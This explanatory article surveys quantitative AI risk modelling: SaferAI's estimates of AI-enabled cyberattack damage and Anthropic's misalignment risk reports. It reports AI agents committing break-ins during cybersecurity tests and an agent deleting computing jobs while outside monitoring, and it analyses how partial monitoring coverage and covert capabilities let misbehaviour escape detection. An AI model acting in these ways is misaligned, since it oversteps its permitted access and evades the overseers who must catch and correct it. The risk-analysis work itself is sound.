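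The third step is to estimate the baseline, the damage attackers would do without useful AI. This takes a lot of guesswork. In one scenario, a ten-person gang extorts small firms with ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays). To count such gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", the crews that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that roughly 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those targeted firms of the right size, that 40% of those stole data as well as encrypting it, and that 29% of those got in through a flaw in a public-facing program. That leaves about ten gangs, though the estimate falls to one with stricter assumptions and rises to 40 with looser ones.

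Each gang makes an estimated 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. To succeed, a gang has to get in (60%), run its own code (50%), gain higher privileges (70%), spread through the network (65%) and deploy the ransomware (80%). Each percentage is the estimated chance that a step works if the previous one did. Multiplied together, they give a success rate of about 11%, leaving aside steps that rarely fail. Roughly 30% of the victims then pay.

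Multiplying the probabilities of so many steps makes the result sensitive to small changes. If AI added ten percentage points to each of the five steps, the success rate would rise from 11% to 23%. But if a panel of experts overestimated every step by ten points, the estimate would also roughly double, without any single answer looking unreasonable.

The range of one to 40 gangs also makes the baseline in dollars very uncertain, even without AI. Dividing the damage with AI by the damage without it cancels out much of that uncertainty. The method's ratios are therefore more reliable than its dollar amounts, but a joint framework needs the dollar amounts.

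### From benchmark tasks to uplift

The fourth step is to choose *risk indicators*, measurable things that let an analyst infer a factor nobody observes directly. Experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI would be good evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date when the next model appears. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks, which are cheap to run on every new model. They reviewed about two dozen and chose Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They linked each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant. Neither tests whether a model can write a convincing email to a stranger or negotiate a ransom.

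The fifth step is *expert elicitation*, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The questions took roughly this form: if this is the hardest benchmark task an AI can reliably solve, and the gang has full access to that AI, how likely is the gang to get into the network? Each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. This method of having specialists revise their estimates after feedback is called a Delphi study.

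The nine specialists covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, but each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability and give written reasons for all 50 sets of numbers. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that rate, all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Finding enough people who understand both AI and hacking would probably be harder than finding the money.

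For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the experts. It gave the model descriptions of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked it to answer as each of them. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

This produces a map from benchmark tasks to factors. To use it, an analyst has to decide what level of difficulty a real AI system has reached, which is hard because AI systems can fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result SaferAI knew of in late 2025 came from OpenAI's Codex agent running o3, which found five of the flaws. SaferAI's difficulty ranking placed them 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. That run is 14 tasks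 long, since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105.

SaferAI therefore treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. The agent had found only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. An attacker may need only one flaw to get in, so finding those three could matter more than missing the twelve easier ones.

### Combining the estimates

In the sixth step, SaferAI puts the estimates into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. The probabilities for each quantity depend only on the quantities whose arrows point to it. Here, arrows run from the benchmark results to the factors, and from the factors to the annual damage. When an analyst enters a benchmark result, the network selects the experts' estimates for that level of ability.

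If an attack requires every step to succeed, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the experts estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had worked. If either of two methods is enough, the network calculates the chance that at least one works. With chances of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

A Monte Carlo simulation then produces the range. In each run, the program picks one expert at random, samples a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the annual damage. Each run uses only one expert because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them. Mixing experts would average this out and make the range too narrow.

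The range shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* annual damage and leaves out chance variation from year to year. If 5% of the draws exceed $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that the long-run average is that high, which is different from a 5% chance of losing that much next year. To get the risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted, an analyst would have to simulate individual years within each draw. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension but leave it out to keep their first attempt simple.

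### What the nine models produced

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI of late 2025. The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Target and attack | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small firms and regional banks; phishing and diverted invoices | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people | Organizations with sensitive data; theft and extortion | Higher |
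| One to three people | Small firms; stealing log-ins to sell | Higher |
| Ten-person gang | Banks, shops and telecoms; flooding services with traffic | Higher |
| Ten-person gang | Small firms; ransomware | Higher |
| Ten-person gang | Large firms; ransomware | Lower |
| State-level group | Regional power company; sabotage | Higher |
| State-level group | Multi-state power company; sabotage | Higher |
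| Top state agency | Weapons maker; espionage | Lower |

They also considered a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimates rose again.

The two decreases are odd, since a criminal who finds AI unhelpful can simply not use it. The simulated experts explained that AI at this level would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation calculates the average as

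(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

With a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the average is 13.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5–15, the average drops to 10. The estimated damage then falls by about a quarter, although nobody has judged that AI makes the attack harder. The same problem lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, so some of the increases are probably too small.

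Human experts and experts simulated by a language model both assessed the ransomware scenario for small firms. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The humans also gave more weight to extreme outcomes. As a result, they predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. If the humans are right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios are too low.

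The humans also made mistakes. One person gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. People whose estimates were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, although one would expect them to if they noticed that most colleagues disagreed. The language model sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, even though it was told in its instructions that this AI could do everything the weaker one could.

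No single factor explains the increases across the nine scenarios. Attackers making more attempts was never the main cause, partly because, in the simulated experts' view, a gang that attacks more often is more likely to attract the police. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think they can help rank risks. The ranking also needs care, because phishing shows the largest increase even though neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. That result must come mostly from the language model's general knowledge.

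The results are also a year old. Cybench scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025 (on 37 of the tasks), and AI has improved a great deal since, as the agent break-ins of 2026 showed. The estimates for an AI that solves both benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to the present than those labelled state of the art. The method can't estimate losses beyond that point, because it gives the same answer for every model that can solve all the tasks, even if some are much more capable than others.

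*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that participants at a workshop of 22 experts were worried about saturated benchmarks and wanted tests designed for specific risk scenarios. They saw more promise in open-ended tests such as cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI system has to carry out a whole attack. SaferAI is working on adding cyber ranges and incident records to its models. But new indicators require eliciting new estimates, so the mapping from test scores to risk will always lag somewhat behind the AI systems it is meant to cover.

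### Asking for the total instead

A simpler approach would be to describe an AI system to specialists and ask them how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. A critic of SaferAI's method has argued that this would give better estimates, mainly because the formula omits how its factors affect each other. For example, more people will attempt attacks if they become more profitable, while companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in if losses mount. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software, though they may struggle to install all the fixes in time. A specialist who gives a single total can allow for these effects, at least roughly.

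The effects that the formula leaves out could easily outweigh those it includes. In the invented example, AI raises the average damage per attempt from $20,000 to $30,000, and attackers' profits would probably rise too. If higher profits attracted 240 attackers instead of 120, the annual damage would be $108 million instead of $54 million. If companies improved their defences until only 7.5% of attempts succeeded, the annual damage would be $27 million, not far above the figure without AI.

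SaferAI's researchers reply that specialists find narrow questions easier to reason about. Two people who give different totals may have imagined different attacks. Narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to picture the same attack, so any remaining disagreement is about the facts. The researchers also cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates when they broke a question into parts. A single total also wouldn't show which part of an attack AI makes easier.

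The Delphi workshop supports some of this. The specialists disagreed about whether an AI that excels at programming would also be good at negotiating ransoms. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because technical skill isn't the main obstacle. LockBit, once the leading ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. The specialists might never have raised these points if they had been asked only about total damage.

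The critic did not accept that easier agreement is an advantage, arguing that if specialists agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the two. Using only their narrow answers hides most of the uncertainty inside a formula that the organizers chose. Murray and colleagues concede part of this in their methodology paper, where they note that splitting up a step forces the analyst to name particular routes and miss others. They add that if specialists imagine different mechanisms for each part, the combined estimate may not describe any coherent attack.

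The critic is right that careful inputs can't compensate for a missing effect that could double or halve the result. But this doesn't show that specialists would judge the missing effects correctly if asked for a total. SaferAI has a good case that the breakdown is useful as an explanation, since a company choosing between better passwords and better backups needs to know which steps AI is making easier. The case for the total's accuracy is weaker, and SaferAI's researchers admit that the older studies may not apply to this kind of model.

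An analyst could ask the same specialists for both direct estimates and narrow answers, as SaferAI would like to do. If the direct estimates were five times the product of the narrow answers, either the formula would be missing something important or the specialists would be contradicting themselves. Their explanation of the gap would probably be more informative than either number.

### Fixed defences and missing checks

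SaferAI's researchers list their calculation's most important omissions. It treats the factors as independent, although there would probably be more attackers when attacks succeed more often. It also assumes that defences stay as they were before AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, which is plausible for a small water company but less so for a large bank.

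Jackson and colleagues describe a rival method that includes defences in the Bayesian network. It estimates whether an AI-enabled threat exceeds a limit set by a government or company, without working through individual attacks. The method can account for fixed defences but not for feedback between losses and defences, because the arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network can't form a loop. An analyst can get around this by giving each year its own copy of the network, so that this year's losses affect next year's defences, but then the experts must estimate many more numbers.

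The nine models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which would bring the AI system's own security flaws into the estimate. The probability should apply only to the damage that AI adds. In the invented example, if 40% of attackers could jailbreak the model and the rest carried on without AI, the annual damage would be about $20 million + 0.4 × $34 million, or $33.6 million. FAR.AI's figures for the cost of a reliable jailbreak would help estimate this percentage.

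The estimates also account poorly for very large losses. The experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, and few people can intuitively factor a one-in-a-thousand disaster into an average. Murray and colleagues think this probably makes their totals too low, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

The most serious limitation is that nobody has checked the models against real incidents. Checking them would be hard even with good data. Jackson and colleagues point out that sources differ widely in how they estimate damage, and that the common databases of software flaws don't usually record whether an attack involved AI. As more criminals use AI, it also becomes harder to observe the baseline, which is what they would have achieved without it.

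The models make some testable predictions. One model implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will launch many more attacks, enough for companies that track the gangs to notice. If AI reaches that level and the increase doesn't appear, something in the model needs correcting. SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. These would be a cleaner test because AI, attackers and defences all change at once in the real world.

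### Biological and chemical attacks

SaferAI has started applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The formula can stay the same, with deaths in place of dollars, but there is much less evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened, without the decades of breach reports available to experts on cyberattacks. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, as well as people who can interpret AI test results.

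The absence of attacks is some evidence about their baseline rate. If there has been no attack of a given kind in 30 years, an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in ten years. (At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be e⁻³, or 5%.) But this is only an upper limit, and it applies to a world without capable AI. The true baseline could be a thousand times lower, in which case a tripling of the risk by AI would add a thousandth as many expected attacks.

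Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) uses a simpler model that starts from an experimental result instead of a benchmark score. The model estimates how much the risk would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering students to make a virus as complex as influenza. Its other inputs come from historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Starting from an experiment requires fewer inferences, because an experiment with students measures something close to the factor of interest. However, Bengio and colleagues note that such experiments are rare, expensive, and legally and ethically restricted, and that researchers sometimes withhold sensitive results. Chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones.

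Multiplying a baseline by a ratio doesn't work when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If no such attacks happen today, the experts have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts directly. Loss of control also has no baseline without AI, and SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to it.

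## Estimating harm from misaligned systems

Misaligned AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so analysts can't start by counting cases, as they can count gangs when estimating losses from ransomware. The absence of such catastrophes so far is also weak evidence about how often to expect them. If companies have used capable agents widely for two years, the calculation used for the upper limit on the rate of biological attacks gives a limit of about 1.5 AI catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing.

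The cause of the harm is also hard to observe. A misaligned system does harm because of what it tends to do in different circumstances, and tests cover only some of them. Two models with identical test results may behave differently in a situation that no tester thought of.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has published one of the most detailed attempts to assess this risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. When Anthropic introduced this requirement in February 2026, it wrote that the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy's list of required contents is less specific. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it does not have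 to estimate a probability or an amount of harm.

The second report is the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*. Its chapter on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased model called Model 2. The threat is that a model with extensive access inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

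Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent, and splits it into three terms:

total risk = covered pathways + other pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment.

The first two terms cover misalignment that arises naturally, without anyone putting it there on purpose. "Covered pathways" are eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined individually, ranging from a model doing poor work on safety research to one interfering with government decisions. "Other pathways" are any routes not on that list, similar to the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. The last term covers misalignment that a person or another AI system planted.

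Anthropic then splits the covered pathways again:

covered pathways = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent misalignment.

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour across a broad range of situations, so it should turn up in testing, while context-dependent misalignment appears in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. Each of these three terms is a product:

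probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

An analyst could put numbers into these formulas and simulate the result, as SaferAI did for misuse. Anthropic uses words.

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
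| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, combining probability and harm | Likely |

The first row has a probability of one. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its models' recent break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The harm estimate in that row therefore depends only on how bad the consequences could be and how well the safeguards work.

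The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the formulas are accounting identities. They are true by definition and help only if someone can measure the parts. Stating probabilities in words makes this harder. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had written together, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. One reader of Anthropic's second row might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and assume that safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm, which gives 2%. Another might use 0.1% and 20%, which gives 0.02%. Both readings fit the wording, but the results differ by a factor of a hundred.

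Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". As Mowshowitz noticed, the total risk must then be at least "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The choice between "low" and "very low" for the covered pathways therefore matters less than it seems.

A footnote in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives one of the few numbers for severity. Its example of the harm that most concerns Anthropic is a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A 50% increase adds one percentage point if the likelihood starts at 2%, and ten if it starts at 20%. This measure of the severity of misalignment therefore depends on another probability, which is disputed.

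### How the rating rose

Anthropic has changed the wording of its risk rating over four assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 rating, for Claude Opus 4.6, was nearly identical. The *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the rating became "low".

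The April rating shows how coarse a verbal scale is. The risk had risen, but apparently not enough to reach the next label, and readers can't tell from the wording whether it had risen by a tenth or tripled.

The August increase is also odd because Anthropic considers its arguments strong enough to support "very low" for the covered pathways. It chose "low" because it had become less certain, and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, calls the increase a precaution that the company's formal reasoning didn't require.

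The increase would look less like a precaution if the risk were expressed in numbers. Suppose an assessor's arguments imply a risk of 0.1%, but the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the arguments are badly wrong and the risk is really 5%. The expected risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, six times what the arguments imply. An estimate should include this doubt about the reasoning, which can easily be its largest part. If the break-ins made it more likely that the arguments were wrong, Anthropic's estimate should have gone up even if every argument still looked sound.

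The ratings also cover slightly different events. In February, Anthropic included catastrophes that begin with a model's innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation. According to Mowshowitz, the August edition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Losses from these errors involve no attacker or malicious user, so if the misalignment estimate leaves them out, a joint framework has to count them in a separate row.

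### From no sign of misalignment to low risk

Much of the August assessment depends on Anthropic's inference that its models probably aren't severely misaligned, because it has looked for severe misalignment and found none. This inference holds only if the search would have detected severe misalignment. Anthropic therefore first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. It accepts that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

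When a search for misalignment finds nothing, Bayes' theorem shows how much the remaining probability of misalignment depends on the quality of the search. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous form of misalignment, and testing and monitoring then find nothing. For simplicity, assume they never raise a false alarm.

| Chance that the search would reveal the misalignment | Chance that it exists, after a search that found nothing |
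|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A good search cuts the estimate by a factor of about 18, while a poor one barely changes it. If the analyst is 90% confident that the search is good, the overall estimate is about 1.5%, and two-thirds of that comes from the 10% chance that the search is poor. Once a developer has run a lot of tests, it can therefore lower its estimate more by checking how well the tests work than by running more of the same.

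Anthropic's researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the misbehaviour was easy to notice, which suggests that the company would notice similar misbehaviour if it arose naturally. This is weaker evidence that it would notice misalignment that arises in some other way and looks different. Anthropic lists related limitations of the assessment: models may have stronger covert abilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

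Mowshowitz accepts the first claim for current models and agrees that people would probably have noticed pervasive misalignment, but he objects to Anthropic taking comfort in the difference between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might be misaligned mainly when it has a lot to gain, which is also when misalignment would do the most damage. If so, misalignment that testers rarely see could be worse than misalignment they see often.

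Another objection concerns the last factor in the product. Anthropic thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, because if misalignment affects most of what a model does and is still unknown, it must already have escaped detection. The factor has to be estimated for cases where detection has failed. If safeguards usually prevent 80% of the harm but only 30% after testing has failed, the share that gets through rises from 20% to 70%, and the risk is 3.5 times as high.

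#### Repeated attempts and incomplete monitoring

Anthropic also argues that a model would probably have to try many times before it did catastrophic damage, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Suppose monitoring covers half of a model's activity and flags 60% of harmful attempts in that half. If each attempt is equally likely to fall in either half, it has a 30% chance of being detected. The chance of missing all of ten attempts is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

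But monitoring may cover some systems fully and others not at all. If all ten attempts then occur in the same system, there is a 50% chance that the system is unmonitored and nobody detects any of them. The average coverage is the same in both cases, but the chance of missing every attempt is about 18 times as high.

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026), Anthropic told investors in October that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while running outside the monitoring. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company also didn't discover that its models had committed break-ins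 during cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs.

These cases give an outsider grounds for entering a lower detection rate than the word "likely" suggests, at least for the activities involved, though they don't prove that anything worse went unnoticed. The security blogger considers the incident write-ups the useful part of the report and the worded ratings the least interesting part. This seems right for someone building a risk model, since incidents, unlike worded ratings, can inform a detection rate.

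#### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence about behaviour that causes immediate and visible damage, but much weaker evidence about damage that takes months to surface, such as flawed safety research.

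The review of the August chapter is lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says the review questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

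In its review of Anthropic's February chapter on automated research, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". When reviewers accept a conclusion but doubt the argument for it, some of their confidence must come from elsewhere, such as general experience with the models. That may be reasonable, but a joint framework would need to record that other source as a separate input, or nobody will know what to revise when it changes.

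### Multiplying judgements

Other researchers have made numerical estimates. The best-known early attempt is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He broke the question into six steps and assigned each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

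| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
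| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. Using lower and higher values that also seemed defensible, Carlsmith got results from about 0.1% to about 40%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who estimated the same steps got totals from far below 1% to above 75%.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows an advantage of writing the steps down. Readers who disagree can say which step is wrong, and analysts can update some steps without changing the others. Events since 2021 are relevant to only some of the steps. An analyst who now treats the first two as settled and leaves the rest unchanged gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

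Critics replied that long chains tend to produce low estimates. People hesitate to assign a probability of 95% to a step, even when the earlier steps would make it nearly certain, and multiplying six hesitant answers gives a small number. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks have the same weakness, but the analysts could at least compare some of the steps with past attacks. Much of the disagreement about Carlsmith's estimate concerns his third step, the difficulty of alignment, for which there is no comparable record of past cases.

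#### A bowtie with opinions as inputs

Safety engineers in the oil and chemical industries often use a bowtie diagram. The event they fear, such as a gas leak, is in the middle. Lines run to it from its possible causes on the left, and from it to its possible consequences on the right. Each line passes through barriers, which either prevent the event or limit the damage. If the engineers know how often each cause arises and how often each barrier fails, they can calculate how often to expect each consequence.

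The bowtie diagram suits loss of control fairly well because it distinguishes between preventing an AI system from escaping control and limiting the consequences if it does. A June 2026 preprint combined a bowtie with Monte Carlo simulation to quantify the risk, using published opinions as inputs.

A simulation can carry the uncertainty in its inputs through to the result, but it can't make those inputs more accurate. If published estimates of a barrier's failure rate range from 1% to 50%, drawing from that range 100,000 times gives a smooth curve of what experts believe, rather than the actual failure rate. More draws would reduce the simulation's statistical error but not the error in the estimates. Many of the experts have also read the same papers and each other's work, so 20 similar estimates may contain little more information than two or three.

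An estimate can also be far too low if it assumes that barriers fail independently when one cause could defeat them all. Suppose three barriers each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model has an ability that defeats all three, the chance of total failure is about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one cause a *common-cause failure*. It is a greater danger for misalignment than for gas leaks, because the same model faces every barrier. For example, Anthropic's tests, monitoring and ability to respond all rely on the claim that its models lack covert capabilities.

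### Mapping failures of control without probabilities

Some safety engineers think that failure probabilities are the wrong place to start. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) after observing that complex systems can fail even when every part works as designed. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controllers fail to keep it within safe limits. These controllers may be machines, people, companies or regulators.

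The accompanying method of analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers have begun to apply to loss of control of AI. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who can instruct or restrain whom and what information comes back. Third, they examine how each control action could become unsafe. Fourth, they look for what might cause that to happen.

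Take the company that rents out an email agent. One control action is an operator's order to stop the agent. STPA asks about four kinds of failure:

- The operator doesn't give the order when it is needed.
- The operator gives it when stopping is itself dangerous, for example while the agent is halfway through changing a network's settings.
- The order comes too early or too late.
- It doesn't stay in force long enough, and the agent restarts.

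The analysts then look for causes. For example, the alarm may go to a team that has no authority to stop the agent, or two teams may each believe the other is watching. These failures can happen even when every component works, and the same questions apply whether the agent is misaligned, hijacked or mistaken.

An analyst who applied the method to the agent that deleted computing jobs would have found a line missing from the diagram, because nobody was receiving information about what the agent was doing. The analyst could have found this gap before any damage occurred, without estimating how often agents delete things.

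STPA produces a list of scenarios and requirements, such as "someone with authority to stop the agent must receive its alarms". The list is useful to designers, and it helps analysts check the "other pathways" term in Anthropic's formula by giving them a systematic way to look for what they missed. But STPA doesn't rank the scenarios. A company that can fix only ten of 200 problems still has to make some judgement of likelihood and severity to choose which ten. Analysts also can't add such a list, or SaferAI's qualitative work on loss of control, to SaferAI's cyberattack estimates to get one total.

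The two approaches can work together. An STPA scenario can become a row in a risk model. It also suggests useful measurements, such as the time between the first warning and the order to stop, which a company could measure in a drill.

### One company's models now, or all AI until 2100

Public debate usually concerns a different number, the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In February 2026, a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median estimate of 25% by 2100. A reader who compares this with Anthropic's "low" might conclude that one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

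Both estimates may be right because they cover different things. Anthropic assesses the models it had on one date and will assess their successors in later reports. The survey covered all developers' models until the end of the century, most of which don't exist yet.

A 25% risk spread evenly over the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 is about 0.4% per year, or about 0.2% per half-year, which is roughly the longest gap between Anthropic's reports. If five similar companies contribute equally to that risk, each accounts for about one chance in 2,600 per half-year, which many people would call low.

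Conversely, if the whole industry ran a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe every half-year, the total risk over the 74 years to 2100 would be about 14%. At 1% every half-year, it would be about 77%. People could call either half-yearly figure "low" in conversation, but the higher one makes catastrophe by 2100 more likely than not.

A constant rate is useful only for comparison, because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in whatever years AI systems overtake human abilities. Some think the risk will fall if humanity gets through those years. Harm may also arrive long after its cause. For example, Anthropic is concerned that a current model could affect how later models turn out, in which case a catastrophe in 2035 might belong partly in the estimate for 2026. A joint framework needs a rule for how to divide such harm between years, or successive reports will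 count the same catastrophe several times or not at all.

In February, Anthropic also made a distinction that surveys usually don't, between the risk its own systems add to the risk from everyone else's and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be small when the worldwide risk is large, just as a jailbreak can add little to what criminals can already do.

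#### How much the surveys vary

The 59 leaders are not a random sample. People who think AI could end civilization are more likely than others to build careers around preventing it, so this group would probably give a high median even if the true risk were low. Their expertise still gives their estimates some weight, but it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of selection.

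Surveys of other groups have produced lower figures. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Other participants were asked about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups differed by chance. Estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two without any disagreement about AI.

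In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting shorter-term events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but neither moved much towards the other.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

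In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is past frequency, which insurers can use because car drivers are much alike, but no class of past events resembles extinction by AI. The second is a theory like the physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for governments to treat an opinion as a measurement because it is expressed as a probability.

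Even a good forecasting record is limited evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, because most forecasters' records come from questions with far less extreme probabilities. Someone who regularly gives a 1% chance to events that happen 0.1% of the time would need to make hundreds of such forecasts before the mistake became obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, and they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

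A government, like a company deciding whether to release an agent, will act on some guess about the risk whether or not it writes one down. But that doesn't give a minister any reason to prefer an estimate of 25% to one of 0.38%.

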